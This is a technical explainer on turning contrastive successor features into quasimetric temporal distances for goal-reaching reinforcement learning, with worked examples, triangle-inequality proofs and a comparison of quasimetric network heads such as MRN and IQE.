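# Quasimetric and temporal-distance representations built from contrastive successor features

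## What must a reader know about goal-reaching agents, contrastive learning and distances?

A temporal distance measures how long it takes, or how unlikely it is, to get from one state of the world to another. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A temporal distance is useful when the agent's task is to reach a goal. For example, a robot arm that must push a puck to a marked spot learns faster with some measure of how far it still has to go. Nobody can write that measure by hand for a camera image or a robot with dozens of joints, so researchers train neural networks to estimate it from recordings of past behaviour. One family of methods starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from random pairs. These methods then convert the result into a quasimetric, a distance that may be different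 from A to B than from B to A.

### States, goals and occupancy

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards, and its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a.

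Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy π(a | s, g), which takes a goal state g as an input and tries to reach it. One simple reward serves for every goal: 1 − γ for each step the agent spends at g, and zero otherwise. The value of a policy is then exactly its discounted occupancy of g,

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = g | s₀ = s), with k = 0, 1, 2, …

A goal-reaching agent's value function at state s is the probability of finding the agent at goal g at a random future time K, where K takes the value k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the average look ahead is 99 steps. Fixing the first action as well gives p(g | s, a), which serves as the Q-function. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the equality also holds for continuous states, with the probability density of arriving at the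 goal on the next step as the reward. Any method for estimating probabilities can therefore be used to estimate a value function.

Occupancy decreases as the goal gets farther away. An agent that reaches g after exactly H steps and stays there has occupancy γᴴ at g, so the negative logarithm of occupancy is proportional to H. At γ = 0.9, a goal five steps away has occupancy 0.59 and a goal ten steps away has occupancy 0.35.

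Dayan's 1993 successor representation stores future visits instead of future rewards. It is a table with one row per state, and each row holds the expected discounted number of visits that a policy makes to every other state. Multiplying the table by a list of rewards gives the policy's value under those rewards, so the same table can be reused when the rewards change. A table is impractical when the states are images. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead describe each state by a short vector of features and store the expected discounted sum of those vectors along the policy's future path.

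### Training a network to recognise the future

Contrastive reinforcement learning, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, is the starting point for the distances that follow. Its training data are recorded trajectories. The algorithm picks a state and action from a recording, draws a random delay K as above, and reads off the state K steps later. That makes a positive pair. A negative pair joins the same state and action to a later state from a random place in the data. One network turns (s, a) into a vector φ(s, a), and a second turns the later state into ψ(g). Their inner product is the score

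f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g).

This score is the contrastive critic, and the two vectors are the contrastive successor features.

In the simplest version the critic is a yes-or-no classifier: a logistic function squeezes f into a probability that the pair is positive. With as many positives as negatives, a perfect classifier outputs p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)], where p(g) is the share of g among all later states in the data. Solving for the score gives

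f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

If g makes up a tenth of all later states, occupancies of 0.59 and 0.35 give scores of 1.78 and 1.25. Since p(g) does not depend on the action, the action with the highest score is also the most likely to lead to the goal.

Most later work replaces the classifier with a loss from the InfoNCE family, which poses a multiple-choice problem. A batch of N positive pairs yields an N × N table of scores, with row i for the state and action (sᵢ, aᵢ), column j for the later state gⱼ, and the true pairs on the diagonal. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, write out both directions:

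forward loss = − Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

backward loss = − Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ, aⱼ, gᵢ) ]

The forward loss normalises along a row, which trains the network to pick the right later state out of N for a given start. The backward loss normalises down a column, which trains it to pick the right start for a given later state. The symmetrised loss is the sum of the two.

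All of these losses train the critic towards the same log ratio, but they leave different offsets undetermined. Adding any function of g to the critic does not change the backward loss, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the optimum of this loss with an unknown C(g) in the denominator. Similarly, adding any function of (s, a) does not change the forward loss. An offset that leaves both losses unchanged must depend only on g and also only on (s, a), so it must be a constant. This constant is the single free parameter that *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives for the symmetrised loss.

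| Loss | Normalises over | What stays free at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classifier | nothing | nothing |
| Forward InfoNCE | later states | a function of (s, a) |
| Backward InfoNCE | state–action pairs | a function of g |
| Symmetrised InfoNCE | each in turn | one constant |

These optima hold for a perfect critic and, in the InfoNCE rows, a very large batch. The forward offset is a problem because it can differ between actions and so distort their ranking. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the offset towards a constant, while *Arrive and Survive* (2026) estimates it from random goals and subtracts it.

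*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training aligns each φ(s, a) with the average of ψ over the states that follow. Under that assumption, the name "successor features" is literally correct, because φ is the successor feature of ψ up to the factor 1 − γ.

The full algorithm alternates between fitting the critic, adjusting the policy towards actions with high scores, and collecting new recordings. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round improves the policy up to an error term. Their proof requires a finite table of states, a perfect critic and a filter on the training data, but they dropped the filter in their main experiments because it could hurt performance. The critic also learns from recordings made in pursuit of many different goals, so it measures the occupancy of the behaviour policy,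 the mixture of policies that produced the data, rather than that of the policy now pursuing g.

The method still beat every baseline on five of six tasks in AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning only from fixed recordings. In the two largest mazes, with five critics, it reached the goal in 48.6% and 54.1% of attempts, compared with 39.6% and 47.5% for IQL, a strong method of the older kind. IQL did better in the simplest maze.

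### Distances that depend on direction

A metric is a function d(x, y) that is never negative, equals zero from any point to itself (the identity property), has the same value in both directions (symmetry), and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A quasimetric has the same properties except that it need not be symmetric. An example is driving distance in a town with one-way streets. The drive from the station to the shop may be 100 metres and the drive back 500 metres, because the return route goes round the block. The triangle inequality still holds, because driving through a third place can't be shorter than the shortest route.

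*Learning Temporal Distances* does not allow a quasimetric to be zero between two different points. The formal definition in the 2025 paper by Myers and colleagues does, since it requires only that d(x, x) = 0. Their method relies on this because it sets the distance from a state to that same state paired with an action to zero.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) considers the smallest number of steps from s to g in a deterministic world. This travel time is a quasimetric. Obstacles, contact between objects and irreversible moves make it differ by direction, and it obeys the triangle inequality because a path from s to g followed by a path from g to u is itself a path from s to u. The ordinary straight-line distance between two learned vectors is symmetric, so it is the same for climbing a hill as for sliding down it.

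When transitions are random, the hitting time, which is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, varies between attempts. This makes it harder to find a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The contrastive critic's score cannot be used directly as a distance because it is generally not zero for a state paired with itself. The successor distance is zero in that case and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is the log of the ratio of the occupancy of g starting from g to the occupancy of g starting from s.

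Some indirect evidence suggests that the triangle inequality matters in practice. In their 2024 benchmark, Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced the inner product in the critic with the negative Euclidean distance between φ and ψ. When they squared that distance, which breaks the triangle inequality, the agents did worse, especially at staying near the goal. But squaring also changes other things, results varied widely between runs, and the best scoring function differed from task to task.

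### Whole futures, one-step backups and stitching

There are two basic ways to learn a value from experience. After the whole future has been recorded, Monte Carlo learning moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards the discounted return that followed. Temporal-difference learning needs only the next step and moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards r + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), where Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) is the network's current estimate. This one-step update is called a backup. Basic contrastive reinforcement learning is a Monte Carlo method because each positive pair comes from a single recording.

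The choice between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning matters for stitching, which means joining pieces of several recorded trajectories to find a route between two states that never occur in the same one. If some recordings run from A to B and others from B to C, but none from A to C, Monte Carlo learning on a table of states can't learn that C is reachable from A. Temporal-difference learning can, because it first gives B a high value for the goal C and then passes that value back to A. But Myers and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that errors compound over long routes, because each estimate rests on another estimate. A quasimetric can connect A to C without these backups, because the triangle inequality limits the distance from A to C to at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

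Stitching may depend less on the learning rule than this picture suggests. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In one set-up, training moved boxes only between adjacent quarters of the board, and the test required a diagonal move. DQN, a temporal-difference method, solved this almost perfectly with one box but failed completely with four, while the Monte Carlo methods already struggled with one. In a second set-up, training started with one of three boxes already in place, and the test started with none in place. All but one of the methods, Monte Carlo ones included, carried over well to the test, and enlarging the critic narrowed the remaining gaps. Results from a grid world with six actions can't settle the question for robots,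 but they make a bigger network a serious alternative explanation for any stitching that a new method achieves.

### What a learned distance is for

The most direct use of a temporal distance is as a value function. The agent takes the action that leaves it nearest to the goal. Myers and colleagues train their policies this way in *Learning Temporal Distances*, and *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes both V and Q as distances to the goal.

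A learned distance can also supply a reward at each step, such as how much the step reduced the distance to the goal. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on videos of successful robot tasks to predict how far apart in time two frames are. It then rewarded the agent with the predicted distance between each frame and the next, plus a bonus for success. The agent succeeded almost every time on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks after 200,000 interactions. The predicted distance is negative for backward steps, so it is a temporal distance but not a quasimetric.

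Planners use distances to score action sequences. A world model is a network that predicts the consequences of actions. It estimates where each of many action sequences would end, and the planner keeps the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. Many such systems measure closeness by straight-line distance between learned vectors, or latents, and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) shows that this fails on a simple task. A wall is enough to cause the problem, because two points on either side of it can be close on the map but far apart on foot. In a two-room test of this kind, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that latent distance was a poor measure of how far away the goal was, while planners with a learned value function nearly always reached it. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) keeps the world model but replaces straight-line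 distance with a learned temporal distance.

A latent-distance reward is any reward computed from the distance between the learned representations of the current state and the goal. It may have an identification problem, meaning that the data and training objective don't fix the reward uniquely, and a second network could fit the same recordings equally well but reward different behaviour. It may also be open to exploitation, where an agent scores well on the learned reward without getting closer to the intended goal. The theory of Bastankhah and colleagues predicts behaviour of this kind in contrastive agents, which head for states whose vectors resemble the goal's even when those states are far from the goal.

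## How does a contrastive score become a distance that obeys the triangle inequality?

The contrastive critic gives high scores to goals that the agent is likely to reach, so its negative looks like a ready-made distance. Leaving actions aside for now, the negative of a perfect critic is

−f(s, g) = −log [p(g | s) / p(g)].

The distance that the critic assigns from a state to itself is generally not zero, so in *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers and colleagues subtract the distance it assigns to the pair (g, g).

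### A state's score against itself

An example has three states, A, B and C, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From A, the agent goes to C with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8. From B, it reaches C with probability 0.5 on each step and otherwise stays at B. It never leaves C.

An agent that starts at B is certainly there at delay 0, which has weight 1 − γ = 0.1. Each further step multiplies the contribution by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The occupancy p(B | B) is 0.1 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.182, so −log p(B | B) is 1.705 in natural logarithms, but a distance from B to itself would have to be zero.

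Including p(g) changes the size of the error but doesn't remove it. If training pairs start equally often from A, B and C, B makes up 10.4% of all later states, and the negated critic gives −0.556 from B to itself instead of 0. The negated critic also violates the triangle inequality, because its value from A to C (0.115) is greater than the sum of its values from A to B (−0.228) and from B to C (0.053), which is −0.175.

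### Subtracting the self-score

The change of variables is

d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

The share p(g) appears in both scores, so it cancels and leaves the successor distance for a fixed policy. Any unknown constant or function of g also cancels, so the yes-or-no, backward and symmetrised losses lead to the same distance. The forward loss does not, because its unknown function of the starting point can differ between g and s.

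| Journey | Occupancy of the end state | Negated critic | Successor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to B | 0.182 | −0.556 | 0 |
| C to C | 1 | −0.148 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.131 | −0.228 | 0.329 |
| B to C | 0.818 | 0.053 | 0.201 |
| A to C | 0.769 | 0.115 | 0.263 |

The route through B now adds up to 0.529, which is more than the 0.263 from A to C, as the triangle inequality requires. The distance also depends on direction. It is infinite from C back to A or B because the agent never goes that way. Myers and colleagues list infinite distances among the limitations of their method.

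### From occupancy to hitting time

Let T be the hitting time of g from s, and count γᵀ as zero if the agent never arrives. Every visit to g happens at time T or later. By the strong Markov property, the agent's future from its first arrival at g has the same distribution as the future of an agent that starts at g. (The ordinary Markov property covers fixed times, and the strong version extends it to random times such as T.) The visits from T onwards are therefore worth p(g | g), discounted by γᵀ for the delay:

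p(g | s) = E[γᵀ] · p(g | g), and so d(s, g) = −log E[γᵀ].

The successor distance is the negative log of E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps the agent takes to reach g. If a clock stops with probability 1 − γ on each step, it is still running after T steps with probability γᵀ, so E[γᵀ] is the probability that the agent reaches g before the clock stops.

The formula reproduces the numbers in the example. The agent reaches B from A after one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise never reaches it, so E[γᵀ] = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the distance is −log 0.72 = 0.329. From B to C, the expectation x satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5x), so x = 0.818 and the distance is 0.201.

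Two of the three quasimetric properties follow immediately. When s = g, the hitting time T and the distance are both zero. When s and g are different states, T is at least 1, so E[γᵀ] is at most γ and the distance is at least −log γ, which is about 0.105 when γ = 0.9.

The derivation assumes discrete states. In a continuous space, the probability of landing on one exact point is usually zero, so the hitting time is infinite. Myers and colleagues still compute a ratio of probability densities for continuous spaces in their experiments, but their theorems don't cover that case.

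### Why the triangle inequality holds

Choose any waypoint w, and let T′ be the first time the agent is at g once it has visited w. Passing through w is only one way of reaching g, so T ≤ T′. The strong Markov property splits the longer journey at w, which gives the proof in two lines:

E[γᵀ from s to g] ≥ E[γᵀ′] = E[γᵀ from s to w] · E[γᵀ from w to g]

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

The second line is the negative logarithm of the first. In the example, the path from A to C through B contributes 0.72 × 0.818 = 0.589 to an expectation of 0.769. The direct jump from A to C contributes the remaining 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

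For a fixed Markov policy, the expected number of steps also satisfies the triangle inequality, because T ≤ T′ on every run, although Myers and colleagues present the inequality as the property that earlier temporal distances lacked in random environments. However, the expected number of steps is infinite whenever there is any chance of never arriving. One run in five from A never visits B, so the expected number of steps from A to B is infinite, while the successor distance is 0.329. The two measures also account for risk differently.

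Probability theorists had already used the same construction without discounting. Blachère and Brofferio, in *Internal Diffusion Limited Aggregation on discrete groups having exponential growth*, described the shape of a randomly growing cluster using a "hitting distance", −ln F(x, y), where F(x, y) is the probability that a random walk from x ever reaches y. Blachère, Haïssinsky and Mathieu (2008), in *Asymptotic entropy and Green speed for random walks on countable groups*, extended this distance to walks that favour some directions, which can make it asymmetric.

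They also wrote the distance as ln G(y, y) − ln G(x, y), where G(x, y) is the expected number of visits to y from x, which is the same subtraction of a self-term. On a group, every point has the same surroundings, so the self-term is constant. In a decision process it varies from goal to goal (1.705 for B and 0 for C in the example), so each goal needs its own correction. Their walks must also have some chance of never returning, or G would be infinite, but discounting removes that restriction. *Random Walk on a Co-Compact Fuchsian Group* (2011) comes closer to the discounted form, since its metric starts from a generating function that weights each hitting time T by rᵀ.

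### When a waypoint costs nothing

Chebotarev (2010), in *The graph bottleneck identity*, studied tables of proximities sᵢⱼ between the points of a directed graph and gave a condition for equality. For several kinds of table, including one that adds up the weights of all routes between two points,

sᵢⱼ · sⱼₖ ≤ sᵢₖ · sⱼⱼ,

with equality exactly when every path from i to k passes through j. Discounted occupancies under a fixed Markov policy fit this pattern. Dividing both sides by sⱼⱼ · sₖₖ turns the formula into the inequality for E[γᵀ] above. The triangle inequality is therefore tight only at a bottleneck. Chebotarev then averages the two directions to obtain an ordinary symmetric distance, whereas the successor distance keeps them apart.

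Two worked examples by Myers and colleagues illustrate the condition. In a chain from 1 to 2 to 3, the agent must pass through 2, and both sides of the inequality equal 2 log(1/γ). In the other example, the agent goes from 1 to either 2 or 3 with equal probability, and then to 4. Going from 1 to 4 still takes two steps, so the distance is 0.211 at γ = 0.9, but the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 add up to 0.904. The difference is log 2, because the agent passes through state 2 only half the time. Merging states 2 and 3 removes this difference.

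The tightness of the triangle inequality's bound depends on how finely the states divide the world. If states are camera images, many slightly different images may show the agent in the same doorway. Even if the agent must pass through the doorway, it is unlikely to pass through any one of those exact states, so the bound through each is loose.

This matters for methods that use the excess as a signal, such as *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026). *NFTR* defines a goal's value as E[γᵀ] and its distance as the negative log of the best value. The agent chooses intermediate goals, and training gives less weight to an intermediate goal w when d(s, w) + d(w, g) exceeds d(s, g). In a deterministic world, the excess is zero exactly when w lies on an optimal path. In the four-state example, however, state 2 has an excess of 0.693 even though going through it wastes no steps. The excess combines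 the length of a detour with the chance of missing w, and Bao and colleagues want to penalise both.

### Choosing the policy

So far the policy has been fixed. When the agent can choose how to act, Myers and colleagues define the successor distance as a minimum over policies:

d(s, g) = min over π of log [p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s)].

Each pair of states gets its own best policy. A policy cannot shrink the ratio by leaving g straight after arrival, because doing so lowers p(g | g) and p(g | s) by the same factor. In hitting-time form, the distance is the negative log of the largest E[γᵀ] that any policy achieves, and T does not depend on what the agent does after arriving.

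The earlier proof no longer applies directly, because the three distances in the inequality may now belong to three different policies. Lemma 3.3 of *Learning Temporal Distances* solves this by joining policies together:

1. Take one policy that goes from s to w and another that goes from w to g. Build a combined policy that follows the first until the agent visits w and the second from then on.
2. Ignore any visits to g before w. The occupancy of g under the combined policy is then at least E[γᵀ from s to w] under the first policy, multiplied by the occupancy of g from w under the second.
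3. The combined policy needs a memory, because its actions depend on whether the agent has already visited w. The minimum in the definition covers only policies without one. For a single goal, though, some memoryless policy is at least as good as any policy with a memory, so the best memoryless policy at least matches the combined one.

Taking logarithms of this result gives the triangle inequality (Theorem 3.4). The argument requires the best policy for each goal to be available, but no single policy has to be best for every goal. Myers and colleagues (2025) point out that such a policy usually doesn't exist, so the optimal distance may not be the successor distance of any single policy.

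To choose actions, the agent needs a distance d(s, a, g) that depends on its first action. The 2024 definition attaches an action to the goal as well, but Lemma 3.1 shows that this second action makes no difference when s and g are different states, because the best policy can simply take it on arrival. The 2025 paper writes the result as

d(s, a, g) = log V(g) − log Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the optimal values for reaching g. The first term does not depend on a, so the action with the smallest distance is the one with the largest Q.

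Three formulas in the printed version of *Learning Temporal Distances* contain slips, although the quasimetric theorem does not depend on them:

- **Equation 10** sets the difference between two critic scores equal to a ratio of occupancies. It should be the logarithm of that ratio.
- **Lemma 4.1** has the ratio upside down, which reverses the sign and would make the distances negative. The correct formula is d(s, a, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s, a)].
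- **The hitting-time special case** concerns an agent that reaches g after exactly H steps and can stay there. The paper gives the distance as H, but it is −H log γ, or 0.105 per step at γ = 0.9. The missing factor does not change which goal is nearer, but it matters when comparing the distance with a count of steps.

### Policies that change with the goal

The triangle inequality holds for one fixed Markov policy and for the best policy towards each goal. It can fail for an imperfect policy that takes the goal as an input, the kind of policy that goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal cost of reaching a goal is always a quasimetric and that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some decision process. It also notes that the costs of an arbitrary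 policy need not form a quasimetric.

Their counterexample has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "next". Suppose the policy chooses "next" when the goal is the next state but "stay" when the goal is two states away. Going from the first state to the second takes one step, as does going from the second to the third. But an agent that starts in the first state with the third as its goal never gets there, so that distance is infinite and violates the triangle inequality.

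The two-line proof fails here because changing the goal changes the agent's behaviour. The distance from s to w describes an agent heading for w, while the distance from s to g describes an agent heading for g, which may never go near w. With a fixed policy, the distances from s to w, w to g and s to g all describe the same random process. With optimal policies, the agent heading for g does at least as well as one that first goes to w and then continues to g. Neither property is guaranteed for an imperfect goal-conditioned policy.

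Recorded data can cause the same failure. Myers and colleagues note in their 2024 appendix that data are no longer Markov when they come from policies at different stages of training, or from a policy whose goals cannot be inferred from the state. They make this point about future actions, but non-Markov data also undermine the hitting-time formula, because the agent's earlier states may then help predict where it goes next.

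Suppose that in some recordings the agent starts at X, steps to Y and stays there, while in others it starts at Y, steps to Z and stays there. Each kind supplies half of the training pairs that start at Y. At γ = 0.9, the occupancy of Y is 0.9 from X but only 0.55 from Y itself, so the log ratio gives a distance of −0.492 from X to Y. The distance from Y to Z is 0.799, and the distance from X to Z is infinite because no recording goes from X to Z. The 2025 paper states that the triangle inequality holds for distances learned by Monte Carlo methods as well as for optimal ones, but it fails for pooled recordings like these.

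Stitching is also needed here. An agent that switched behaviour at Y could get from X to Z in two steps, a distance of 0.211. The measured distances from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to 0.306, but the measured direct distance from X to Z is infinite. A network whose outputs always obey the triangle inequality cannot reproduce these distances, so training has to make either the distance from X to Z finite or one of the other two infinite.

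## How are neural networks built so that their distances always obey the triangle inequality?

A network whose distances always obey the triangle inequality usually has two parts. An encoder f turns each state into a vector, and a second function, the head, computes a distance between two such vectors:

d(x, y) = d_head(f(x), f(y)).

If the head is a quasimetric on vectors, then d is a quasimetric on states for any encoder. The encoder maps any three states to three vectors, and the head obeys the triangle inequality for every three vectors. The encoder may map two different states to the same vector, and then the distance between them is zero.

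Without such a head, training would have to enforce the inequality separately for each triple of states, and a thousand states have about a billion ordered triples. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses a quasimetric head to remove this constraint, which would take the most computation to enforce, from the training problem. The inequality also holds before any training. Bao and colleagues rely on this to ensure that the excess they measure for a detour through an intermediate goal is never negative. But training is still needed to make the distances accurate, because an untrained network's distances are unrelated to travel times, and even an encoder that maps every state to the same vector obeys the inequality.

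### A norm plus a one-way term

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built the head that Myers and colleagues later used for the successor distance. The Metric Residual Network (MRN) adds two terms:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + maxᵢ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))₊

Here φ(x) is a vector, h₁(x) to h_K(x) are K numbers, and (a)₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is the same in both directions. The second is the largest drop in any of the K numbers from x to y. If K = 1, h(x) = 5 and h(y) = 2, the second term adds 3 to the distance from x to y and nothing to the distance from y to x.

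The one-way term obeys the triangle inequality because drops add up. For every i,

hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(z) = [hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)] + [hᵢ(y) − hᵢ(z)] ≤ maxⱼ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(y))₊ + maxⱼ (hⱼ(y) − hⱼ(z))₊.

The right-hand side is never negative and does not depend on i, so it also bounds the largest positive drop from x to z. The norm also obeys the triangle inequality, and the sum of two quasimetrics is a quasimetric.

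In practice, Liu and colleagues used a squared norm, which can violate the triangle inequality. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances are 1 for each short step and 4 for the whole journey, so the direct distance is twice the total through the middle. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, pointed out the error and removed the square, which makes the three distances 1, 1 and 2. The pseudocode in the MRN paper's appendix also takes a square root, although the main text keeps the square.

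The original MRN critic has another problem, which the square root does not fix. It encodes the state and action with one network, e₁(s, a), and the state and goal with another, e₂(s, g). A waypoint therefore has one vector when it is the goal and a different one when the agent starts from it. The head obeys the triangle inequality for any three vectors, but the two legs of a journey through the waypoint do not share a vector there, so the inequality may not hold for the journey. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* instead uses one learned representation for both states and state–action pairs.

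Even so, MRN matched or beat five other critic networks of about the same size on all 12 simulated robot-arm and robot-hand tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. The agent learned faster with only the symmetric term than with only the one-way term, but it did best with both.

### The length of a union of intervals

Wang and Isola's head, Interval Quasimetric Embeddings (IQE), has at most one trained parameter. The encoder maps each state to a table of numbers with several rows. To compare two states on one row, IQE takes the interval in each column from the first state's number up to the second's. If the second number is not larger, there is no interval. The row's distance is the total length the intervals cover, counting overlaps once.

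| Column | State x | State y | Interval from x to y | Interval from y to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | none | 4 to 5 |
| Length covered | | | 4 | 1 |

In this example d(x, y) = 4 and d(y, x) = 1. The first two intervals have lengths 3 and 2, but they overlap between 2 and 3.

The triangle inequality holds because the intervals from x to y and from y to z together cover everything that the intervals from x to z cover, so their total length is at least as great. For any point t in a column's interval from x to z, if y's number in that column is above t, then t lies in the interval from x to y. Otherwise t lies in the interval from y to z.

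IQE then either adds up the rows or takes a weighted mix of their maximum and mean. Both preserve the triangle inequality. The weight in the mix is the only trained parameter. If each row has only one column, the maximum over rows is MRN's one-way term with the signs reversed.

Doubling all the encoder's outputs doubles the IQE distance. Wang and Isola consider this an advantage in training. Their previous head summed components that could never exceed 1, so its gradients shrank as two vectors moved apart.

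### Norms built from convex functions

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, had already designed two heads that apply a function F to the difference between two vectors, so that d(x, y) = F(f(y) − f(x)). The triangle inequality then requires F(a + b) ≤ F(a) + F(b). This is true of every convex function whose output scales with its input:

F(a + b) = 2F((a + b)/2) ≤ F(a) + F(b).

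Deep Norm is a multilayer network that has no bias terms and never gives a negative weight to the output of an earlier layer. Wide Norm computes many stretched Euclidean norms side by side and mixes their maximum with their mean. An extra step separates positive from negative differences, so Wide Norm's output depends on direction. The original Deep Norm could produce negative distances, so Wang and Isola changed its last activation function.

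Pitis and colleagues also allow a concave function to be applied to the distance, which preserves the triangle inequality. This is useful when distances have an upper limit, for example because a teleporter can reach every place in a fixed time.

Wang and Isola compared the heads on a graph of 685,230 web pages and 7.6 million links, where the distance d from one page to another is the smallest number of clicks needed to get there. They trained each network on 2.5 million pairs of pages. They measured the mean squared error in 0.9ᵈ, so an unreachable page has a target of zero instead of infinity.

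| Network | Error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| IQE, sum of rows | 1.08 |
| IQE, mix of maximum and mean | 1.49 |
| Unconstrained network with a penalty for violations | 2.81 |
| Unconstrained network | 3.09 |
| Wide Norm | 3.53 |
| Deep Norm, repaired | 4.76 |
| MRN, repaired | 6.88 |
| MRN, original | 10.82 |
| Best symmetric distance | 17.60 |
| Best inner product of two encoders | 48.11 |

Repairing MRN reduced its error by more than a third, and symmetry increased error on a graph with one-way links. But the unconstrained network had a lower error than MRN, Deep Norm and Wide Norm, so the triangle inequality alone can't explain IQE's lead. The inner product, which is the form of the contrastive critic, did poorly, but it was trained directly on distances and not with a contrastive loss.

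### What the approximation theorems assume

A head that obeys the triangle inequality might still be too rigid to represent some quasimetrics. The proof that MRN is flexible enough starts from an identity that holds for every quasimetric with finite values:

d(x, y) = max over z of (d(x, z) − d(y, z))₊.

By the triangle inequality, d(x, z) − d(y, z) is never more than d(x, y), and it equals d(x, y) when z = y. An encoder can therefore store each state's distance to a set of landmarks z, and MRN's one-way term will recover the distances between states. In the town with one-way streets, the route from the station to the shop is 100 metres and the route back is 500. With both places as landmarks, the encoder stores (0, 100) for the station and (500, 0) for the shop. From station to shop, the differences are −500 and 100, and the larger is the correct distance of 100 metres. From shop to station,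 they are 500 and −100, and the larger is again correct.

With finitely many states, every state can be a landmark and the result is exact. For continuous spaces, Liu and colleagues prove that MRN can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact space (for example, a closed and bounded region) to within any chosen error if K is large enough. Their proof covers the space with small balls and uses the centres as landmarks.

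Wang and Isola prove the same for the version of IQE that mixes maximum and mean. For the version that adds up rows, they prove only that the distortion on n states is at most of order t log² n, where t measures the complexity of the quasimetric. Despite this weaker guarantee, the version that adds up rows performed best on the web graph.

Wang and Isola show that, with a suitable encoder, Deep Norm and Wide Norm are as flexible as MRN. Liu and colleagues had described the two heads as unable to represent every quasimetric because they use only the difference between two vectors. However, MRN's one-way term also depends only on a difference, and both heads can approximate that term.

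The theorems' assumptions exclude some ordinary cases. When the true distance is infinite, a network can only output a large number. On the web graph, IQE with summed rows predicted about 118 clicks on average for unreachable pairs. Distance is also not continuous at the edge of a cliff, where one small step can turn a short way back into a long one. When states have many dimensions, the number of landmarks may have to be very large. The theorems prove only that a good encoder exists, and training may not find it. Many different encoders also produce the same distances.

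### Symmetric heads and separate encoders

The simplest head is the Euclidean distance ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, with the same encoder for both states. Reinforcement learning researchers often call this a Hilbert representation. It obeys the triangle inequality but is symmetric.

Even some symmetric distances cannot be represented exactly in Euclidean space. Pitis and colleagues give a four-point example where B and C are two steps apart, and A and D are each one step from both B and C. In a Euclidean space of any dimension, A and D must both be at the midpoint between B and C, so the distance between these two different points is zero. Deep Norm and Wide Norm represented the same graph without error in two dimensions.

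Using separate encoders for states and goals allows the distance to depend on direction. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this design the Latent Alignment Network (LAN):

d(s, g) = ‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

LAN cannot be asymmetric and also satisfy the identity property. If every state is at distance zero from itself, the two encoders agree everywhere and the distance becomes symmetric. The triangle inequality can fail too, because a waypoint w has one vector as a goal and another as a starting point. The ordinary inequality for norms gives only

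d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, w) + d(w, g),

so the possible violation is as large as the waypoint's distance from itself. Suppose that s has the state vector 0, w has the goal vector 1 and the state vector 3, and g has the goal vector 4. Each leg of the journey through w then has length 1, but the direct distance is 4.

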